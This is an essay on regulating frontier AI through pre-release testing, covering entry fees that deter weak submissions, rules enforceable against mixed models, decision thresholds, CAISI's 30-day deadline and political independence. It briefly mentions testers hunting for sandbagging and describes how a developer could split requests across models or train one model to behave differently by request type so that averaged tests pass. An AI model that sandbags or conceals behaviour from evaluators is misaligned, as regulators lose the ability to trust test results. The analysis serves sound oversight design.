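Even without cheating, developers of bad models may submit them in the hope of passing by luck. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine. A trial costs a company $10 million, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect only $5 million from the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, it can expect $50 million, so it does. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time. Then 56% of the approved drugs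 will be useless. If the regulator cuts a useless drug's chance of passing to 0.5%, the expected return falls back to $5 million, and companies with useless drugs no longer run trials.

In general, a company profits on average from entering when the chance of false approval is greater than the cost of entering divided by the value of approval. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), which studies the same decision, notes that a company that enters for this reason isn't necessarily malicious, since it is only weighing its costs, revenue and chances of approval.

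Drug trials are expensive enough to deter companies from testing many drugs that are unlikely to work. An AI test may cost Larkfield almost nothing, because it has already paid for the training and the regulator runs the test. If approval is worth $500 million and a model exactly at the 1% limit passes 5% of the time, the regulator would need an entry fee of at least $25 million to deter Larkfield from submitting that model. With a fee of only $1 million, the chance of false approval would have to be no more than 0.2%, which requires 619 refusals in a row instead of 299. A smaller fee would deter Larkfield from submitting a worse model. One that complies with 2% of dangerous requests passes the 299-request test about once in 420 attempts, so a fee of $1.2 million would be enough.

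*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI. A developer pays a fee for a licence that limits how much it can earn. The limit depends on the evidence that its model complies and can't exceed a fixed cap. One way to calculate the limit is to repeat the bets, staking the developer's fee instead of the imaginary dollar.

Suppose the fee is $10 million, the cap is $500 million, and Larkfield bets everything on refusal each time. Its licence reaches the cap after 390 refusals in a row, but falls to zero if the model complies even once.

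| Model's true rate of compliance | Chance of reaching the cap | Average value of the licence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 68% | $338 million |
| 1% | 2% | $9.9 million |
| 2% | 0.04% | $0.2 million |

Only the first developer would expect to earn back its fee. A developer could also make smaller bets, and its licence would then survive a few compliances but grow more slowly.

The regulator can pay rewards in stages during the test. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to do this when the developer may stop whenever it likes. If a model doesn't comply, the chance that the developer's stake ever grows 20-fold is at most 1 in 20, and the chance that it ever grows 200-fold is at most 1 in 200. For a $10 million fee, the regulator could therefore let Larkfield earn $100 million when its stake has grown 20-fold, after 299 refusals,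 and another $1 billion when it has grown 200-fold, after 528. A non-compliant developer could expect to earn at most 100/20 + 1,000/200, or $10 million, which is no more than the fee, so it could never expect a profit.

Staged licences might suit products that do more harm as more people use them. They are a poor fit for the most serious dangers, because a limit on Larkfield's earnings doesn't limit the damage one customer could do. The regulator would also have to stop Larkfield from moving the income to another product.

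All these calculations assume that developers know how good their models are and care only about average profit. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may be more cautious, make mistakes or cooperate with one another. Large fees could also keep out small developers with good models and leave the market to a few rich companies.

### Which rules a fee can enforce

Ideally, a fee would keep out every developer whose model breaks the rule and none whose model meets it. The regulator sees how often each kind of result occurs, called the evidence distribution. For Larkfield's rule, one such distribution is 99.5% refusals and 0.5% compliances. Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect scheme exists if and only if the distributions that break the rule form a closed convex set, which is true for only some rules.

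"Convex" means any mixture of two failing distributions also fails. "Closed" means the failing set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the 1% limit fails. Larkfield's rule satisfies both conditions, since it fails any model that complies with at least 1% of dangerous requests, and a mixture of two such models also complies with at least 1%.

The first condition is necessary because an average can't exceed the largest of the values being averaged. If a licence is worth at most $10 million on average to a developer with model A, and at most $10 million to one with model B, it is worth at most $10 million to a developer that chooses between A and B at random for each request. If this mixture complies with the rule but A and B don't, no licence can attract the third developer without also attracting one of the first two. Conversely, when the failing distributions form a closed convex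 set, the regulator can always draw a straight boundary between that set and any given compliant distribution, and then design a licence that is worth more on the compliant side.

To illustrate the problem, Singh and colleagues describe a test with three possible results. The regulator has banned three distributions, and a developer mixes them equally.

| Distribution | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
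|---|---|---|---|
| Banned model A | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Banned model B | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Banned model C | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Equal mixture | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A naive regulator compares the developer's results with each of the three banned distributions separately. If the developer mixes the three, its results will differ from each one after enough observations, so the regulator grants a valuable licence to a developer that has only banned models. If the regulator also bans every mixture of the three, the licence it gives is worth less than the fee, so the developer does not apply.

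Checklists usually violate the condition because a model that misses any item fails. Suppose Larkfield's model passes only if it complies with fewer than 1% of dangerous requests and refuses no more than 5% of harmless ones.

| Service | Complies with dangerous requests | Refuses harmless requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.6% | 1% | Fails |
| Model B | 0.2% | 8% | Fails |
| Each used half the time | 0.9% | 4.5% | Passes |

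The regulator could fail every such mixture, but a developer with a single model that scored 0.9% and 4.5% would then fail too, because its results would look the same. The regulator could also combine the two rates into one weighted score, which would satisfy the theorem but give up the protection of separate pass marks.

The theorem covers developers that can produce any distribution of evidence. A fixed model that answers each question independently can't do that, so the regulator has more room than the theorem suggests. Suppose a hiring model must choose between two equally good candidates and may not favour either one 70% of the time or more. A licence that pays based on one choice can't separate a fair model from both a model biased towards the first candidate and one biased towards the second, but a licence that pays only when two independent choices differ can. The two choices differ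 50% of the time if the model picks each candidate equally often, but only 42% of the time if it picks one of them 70% of the time.

So a regulator with many independent answers can still enforce a checklist. But more answers don't solve the problem of mixing, because a service that divides requests between A and B meets both limits on average.

### The Waterbirds experiment

Singh and colleagues tested their licences on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. A model must classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water, so a model can do well using only the background.

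One developer trained its model in the ordinary way, and the model often relied on the background. The other used a method that improves performance on the group of pictures where the model does worst. To keep out models that relied on the background, the regulator defined the failing set as the first model and all mixtures of it with random guessing, which together form a convex set. The entry fee was 15 and the cap was 250.

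After an initial 300 pictures, the value of the second developer's licence grew to the cap. The first developer's licence never became valuable enough to cover the fee. The difference came mainly from hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land, because the two models gave similar answers on easy ones.

This was a fairly easy case for the regulator, because it built the failing set from the model it wanted to exclude. A real regulator would face models with shortcuts it hadn't seen, and those might fall outside the set.

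In another experiment, the regulator required a model's rates of positive predictions for two groups to differ by less than 60 percentage points. It used a simple measure that tends to overstate the difference. No developer that broke the rule could expect a profit, but some compliant developers with a difference of 50 points also stayed out. Those with a difference of 45 points or less took part.

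### What weights and routing code would add

The regulator in these experiments sees only a model's outputs, and Singh and colleagues argue that trade secrets often prevent regulators from seeing more. If Larkfield has to submit its weights and the routing code that decides which model answers each request, the regulator can deal with mixing much more directly.

The regulator can test models A and B separately and require each to pass. A would fail because it complies with 1.6% of dangerous requests, and B would fail because it refuses 8% of harmless ones. A single model with rates of 0.9% and 4.5% would still pass. The regulator would no longer have to choose between approving the mixture and refusing an honest developer whose results look the same.

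This may be too strict for some products. Developers often have good reasons to use several models, such as sending easy questions to a cheaper one. If Larkfield sends only harmless questions to A, it doesn't matter much that A would comply with dangerous ones. With the routing code, the regulator can test each model on the requests it will receive, and try to make the router send a dangerous request to the wrong model.

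The routing code can also show whether customers are divided in an unfair or risky way, which an average can hide. If Larkfield sent all business customers to A and everyone else to B, the overall rates might still be 0.9% and 4.5%, but every business customer would get a model that broke the first limit.

Larkfield could get around this by training one model to behave like A for some requests and like B for others. The submission would then contain one set of weights and no routing code, and the regulator probably couldn't find the division by reading the weights. The regulator could find it by testing topics and customer types separately, if it tested the right ones. The rule should therefore list the topics and customer types for which the model must separately meet the limit.

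## Turning test results into a decision

Suppose that after a month the regulator has these results. Larkfield's model complied with 18 of 2,000 dangerous requests. It solved 6 of 100 hacking tasks, and a retrained copy solved 25. One of the benchmark scores in the self-report couldn't be reproduced. The regulator has four possible decisions.

| Decision | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
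| Approve | Every pass mark met, low ability even after retraining, no unexplained gap in the self-report | 8 compliances, and 9 hacking tasks after retraining |
| Approve with conditions | Every pass mark met, a dangerous ability, and a test showing that the conditions contain it | 8 compliances and 25 hacking tasks, but no attack team got past the filter |
| Ask for changes | A fault that the developer can probably repair, or a result too uncertain to settle | 18 compliances, or failures in only one language |
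| Refuse | A clear breach with no repair in sight, or doubt about which model the regulator tested | 40 compliances after two attempts at a fix |

The 18 compliances don't settle whether the model is within the 1% limit. In a test of this size, approval requires 12 or fewer. A model exactly at the 1% limit would have less than a 5% chance of producing 29 or more, so 29 would be good evidence of a breach. A result from 13 to 28 supports neither conclusion. Larkfield can't have its approval yet, but a larger test is fairer than a refusal. That test would be a second chance to pass, so the overall limit on false approvals has to cover both tests combined.

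The model needs extra safeguards because of the 25 hacking tasks. *Certified Safe* proposes that each approved model come with a "deployment card", which lists the conditions for legal deployment and the safety and security measures that must continue afterwards. Larkfield's card might ban publication of the weights and limit the model's hacking tools to customers whose identity the company has checked. The regulator should test the model under those conditions and attach only conditions that it can check later. For example, inspectors can compare a customer list with identity records, but they would struggle to check a promise to act responsibly.

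As for the score that the regulator couldn't reproduce, approval should wait if the decision depends on it. Otherwise Larkfield can explain it later.

### Which mistake costs more

A false approval puts a dangerous model on the market, and a false refusal keeps a sound one off it. Let q be the chance that Larkfield's model breaks the rule, given all the evidence. H is the harm if it does and the regulator releases it, and D is the cost of holding back a sound model. Releasing the model costs qH on average and holding it back costs (1 − q)D, so release is the better choice when

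q < D/(D + H).

Larkfield expects to earn $100 million a month from the model. That is only a rough guide to what the public loses from a delay, since some customers would value the model at more than its price and others would use a competitor's. The table shows the highest chance of a breach that the regulator should accept with D set to that figure.

| Harm from a bad release | If refusal means one month's delay | If it means four months' delay |
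|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | 80% |
| $1 billion | 9% | 29% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 4% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.4% |

To use the table, the regulator has to estimate q, which also depends on how many bad models developers submit. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 submitted models break the rule, and the test passes 5% of those and 90% of the sound ones. Then 5 bad models and 810 sound ones pass, so about 0.6% of approved models are bad. That is acceptable for a harm of $10 billion but not for one of $100 billion, for which the test would have to pass fewer than 1% of the bad models.

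Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a model that helps someone grow a pathogen, so the formula can't produce an exact pass mark. But the result varies so much from row to row that using a single standard of proof for every kind of harm would be a mistake.

### What fits into 30 days

The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model. Published examples suggest this is workable but tight. Outside testers have sometimes had only a week, and the British blue team ran out of time even though it was looking only for sandbagging.

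A team of ten has about 1,680 working hours in 30 days. It might divide them like this for Larkfield's model, although the hours are guesses:

| Work | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| Getting the model to run and checking the manifest | 120 |
| Rerunning ten of the developer's results and tracing gaps | 160 |
| Running 20,000 dangerous requests and checking the AI graders | 100 |
| Three attack teams of four people, with 40 hours each | 480 |
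| Retraining and retesting for four dangerous abilities | 480 |
| Writing the report and considering the developer's reply | 160 |
| Total | 1,500 |

This plan works only if the secret questions already exist. It also leaves almost no time for repairs. If an attack team succeeds on day 20, Larkfield has ten days to fix the fault, which leaves the regulator no time to test the fix.

Ten testers at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, cost $250,000 a month, while generating the 20,000 answers costs about $100 at RAND's 2024 price. CAISI hasn't published what a test costs, but its budget gives a rough upper limit. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the budget at $10million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations in the 21 months after its first agreements with developers. If its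 budget stayed the same and all went on testing, the average evaluation cost less than $440,000.

At $300,000 a person, $10 million would pay for 33 people, or three teams of ten. If four developers submitted models in the same month, one would have to wait. A House draft from June implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. Khan expects that even with that budget, the hard part would be hiring experts, whom AI companies pay far more, and building computer systems cleared for secret material.

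### When the deadline passes

The law has to specify what happens to that fourth model on day 31. OpenAI's plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which is the subject of Khan's commentary of the same title, would let the developer release it.

OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and expertise to do so. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could "deploy without penalty".

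OpenAI argues that developers should remain responsible for their own releases, and that evaluations shouldn't discourage them from releasing improvements step by step. It also prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". Under the plan, Congress would give CAISI money and staff before giving it new duties, so it would miss fewer deadlines. OpenAI would also be one of the main beneficiaries of the rule.

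Khan accepts the value of not having one government censor between a company and its customers. But she objects that under this rule, "the consequence of the regulator being too busy is that the model ships". Publishing CAISI's warning wouldn't prevent the release, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe wouldn't undo the damage. She suggests either matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. She also notes that eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a very different one, which would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

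If a model is approved automatically when the government misses its deadline, developers also have a reason to delay the review. Larkfield could submit its model in a busy month, answer questions slowly and wait for the deadline to pass.

*Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 American law let a company start selling a drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected it as unsafe within 60 days. In September 1960, an application for thalidomide, a sedative, reached Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer. She repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time, until reports arrived from Europe in late 1961 that the drug caused severe birth defects. A less stubborn official could have let it through by doing nothing. In 1962, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to actively approve each drug.

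If silence counts as refusal, a regulator can keep a product off the market without giving a reason or making a decision that anyone can challenge. An overworked agency might do this by accident, or a hostile government might do it on purpose.

Deadlines can distort decisions even when missing one doesn't bring automatic approval. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to finish reviews by a deadline, currently ten months for a standard application. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before such a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, officials were rushing to approve drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer.

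Khan's extension seems the best of these options for dangerous abilities. The regulator would have to explain in writing what remained to be tested, and the clock would stop while it waited for the developer to answer its questions. Suppose Larkfield's model still has a 2% chance of breaking the rule, and another month of testing would catch nine out of ten bad models. If the harm would be $10 billion, the extra month would prevent $180 million in harm on average, and the delay would cost $100 million. If the harm would be $1 billion, the month would prevent only $18 million. The law could therefore treat the regulator's silence as approval when the possible harm is modest, and as refusal, with an early right of appeal, when the possible harm is among the worst.

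### Who the testers answer to

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. It had no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

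A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, had described a more formal change, in which three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Six months before, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

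Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Critics fear that the White House will politicise CAISI's decisions and alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. Both news reports rely on unnamed officials, and neither gives an example of a changed finding.

The risk remains because the White House also negotiates with the same companies and wants the United States to lead in AI. Political pressure could also lead to a harsh verdict on a company in dispute with the government, as Anthropic has been. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether either has happened.

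One government could check another's work if it saw the same models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a shorter reason, "Because they're American companies".

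The security argument has some merit, since a model that finds weaknesses in software is most useful to the government that gets it first. But the request would have delayed the better-funded of the two testers when the other had stopped publishing. The administration soon dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Both changes happened within about three weeks, by request rather than by law, so a regulator shouldn't assume a foreign tester will always be available.

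### Protecting the decision from pressure

Congress could give the head of the testing agency a fixed term. That would have made the turnover of 2026 more embarrassing but might not have prevented it. Michael Whitaker had a five-year term as head of the FAA, the aviation regulator, yet he left after 15 months when the presidency changed in January 2025. Congress also has limited power to make dismissal harder. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't restrict the president's power to fire the single head of a powerful agency.

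Publication is cheaper and harder to get around. The regulator could publish its pass marks, scoring rules and number of trials before testing, and the results, the decision and the reasons afterwards. An official who wanted to change a verdict would then have to change numbers that the testers, the developer and perhaps a court had already seen. The regulator would have to withhold its secret questions and any working attack, and the government could stretch that exception to cover anything embarrassing. A law could limit this by requiring the regulator to give Congress everything it withheld.

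A second tester can guard against mistakes as well as pressure. If two testers each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent, requiring a model to pass both lets through only 4% of dangerous models. But if each tester also wrongly fails 5% of sound models, the same rule fails nearly 10% of them. A second tester helps less if both use the same public questions, because they will then tend to miss the same dangerous models.

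It is less clear who the second tester should be. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government has to do the testing at first because no market of independent private testers exists yet. Private firms could take over gradually, with government approval. Khan doubts that private testers are needed while there are only about five frontier developers. Governments usually license private assessors when there is too much work for officials, and a private assessor also has a conflict of interest because the company it assesses pays it. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would avoid that conflict.

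The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), would let a developer appeal an emergency order against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington and after that to the appeals court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only under this section, which would rule out export controls like the ones used in June if they were imposed for the same reason.

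It makes sense for the government to carry the burden of proof when it removes a model already on sale. Before release, the developer should carry it, because otherwise the regulator would have to approve every model whose test results were inconclusive.

Judges can decide whether the regulator followed its published rules and considered the evidence, but they can't easily decide whether a grader misread 18 of the model's answers. A panel of outside experts could settle that in days by regrading them. A full court case might not end until the model is no longer competitive, so many developers would fix the fault and resubmit instead.

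Appeals also favor approval, because officials who expect a lawsuit only when they refuse will tend to approve. Larkfield will challenge a refusal, but nobody has the same reason to challenge a false approval, and the people it might harm don't yet know who they are. The regulator could offset this bias by having a separate team review a random sample of approvals.

### What carries over from drugs and aircraft

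As evidence that approval works, *Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure is from 2024, so it leaves out the mid-air collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people but wasn't a failure of aircraft certification. It also leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, because they happened abroad. The record is still very good, but airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit.

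The FAA's method of agreeing on requirements early carries over well to AI. Under the proposed scheme, a developer would need permission before training a very large model, and would agree with the regulator on requirements and experiments during training. Few companies can afford to train such models, and they all do it in much the same way, so *Certified Safe* expects the process to suit the industry.

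Other parts of drug approval carry over less well. A drug trial measures whether patients get better or worse, whereas the regulator of Larkfield's model counts answers that might help somebody do harm. People may also try to trick a model into being more harmful, which doesn't happen with drugs. The FDA can weigh a cancer drug's side effects against its effect on the cancer, but a general model has too many uses for such a comparison. A medicine is also much easier to recall. In 1937 inspectors recovered the remaining 234 gallons of a poisonous medicine, but nobody could do the same with published weights.

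Critics of the FDA have long argued that people die because drug approval takes too long. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year, although the number was also falling in other countries. Officials have a reason to be too slow, because the public blames them for a harmful drug but rarely notices who died waiting for a good one. Delaying AI models could also hold back a lot of good, in medicine and other fields. But testing a model takes weeks, while drug trials take years, and agreeing on the requirements during training would keep most of the paperwork out of those weeks.

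Requiring approval could also favour big companies. Khan compares the evaluation to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up tries to join the leading developers. OpenAI's answer is to cover only the most capable models, but Khan points out that its plan doesn't specify the threshold or who pays. A test that costs a few hundred thousand dollars is a small burden on a company that has spent $100 million on training, but a $25 million entry fee, meant to deter bad submissions, would be a large one. The FDA waives its fee for a small company's first drug application. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would then need another way to deter bad submissions from small companies.

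The third worry is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Congress tightened the rules in 2020. Khan sees a similar danger in OpenAI's proposal that CAISI develop its methods together with developers, because whoever designs a test largely decides what counts as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but she thinks it should publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over them.

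CAISI will also have to hire people from the companies, since few others know how to test these models. Khan recommends keeping new staff away from decisions about their former employers and requiring departing staff to wait before they return to the industry. A long wait would protect the regulator's independence, but it would deter many of the people it most needs to hire.
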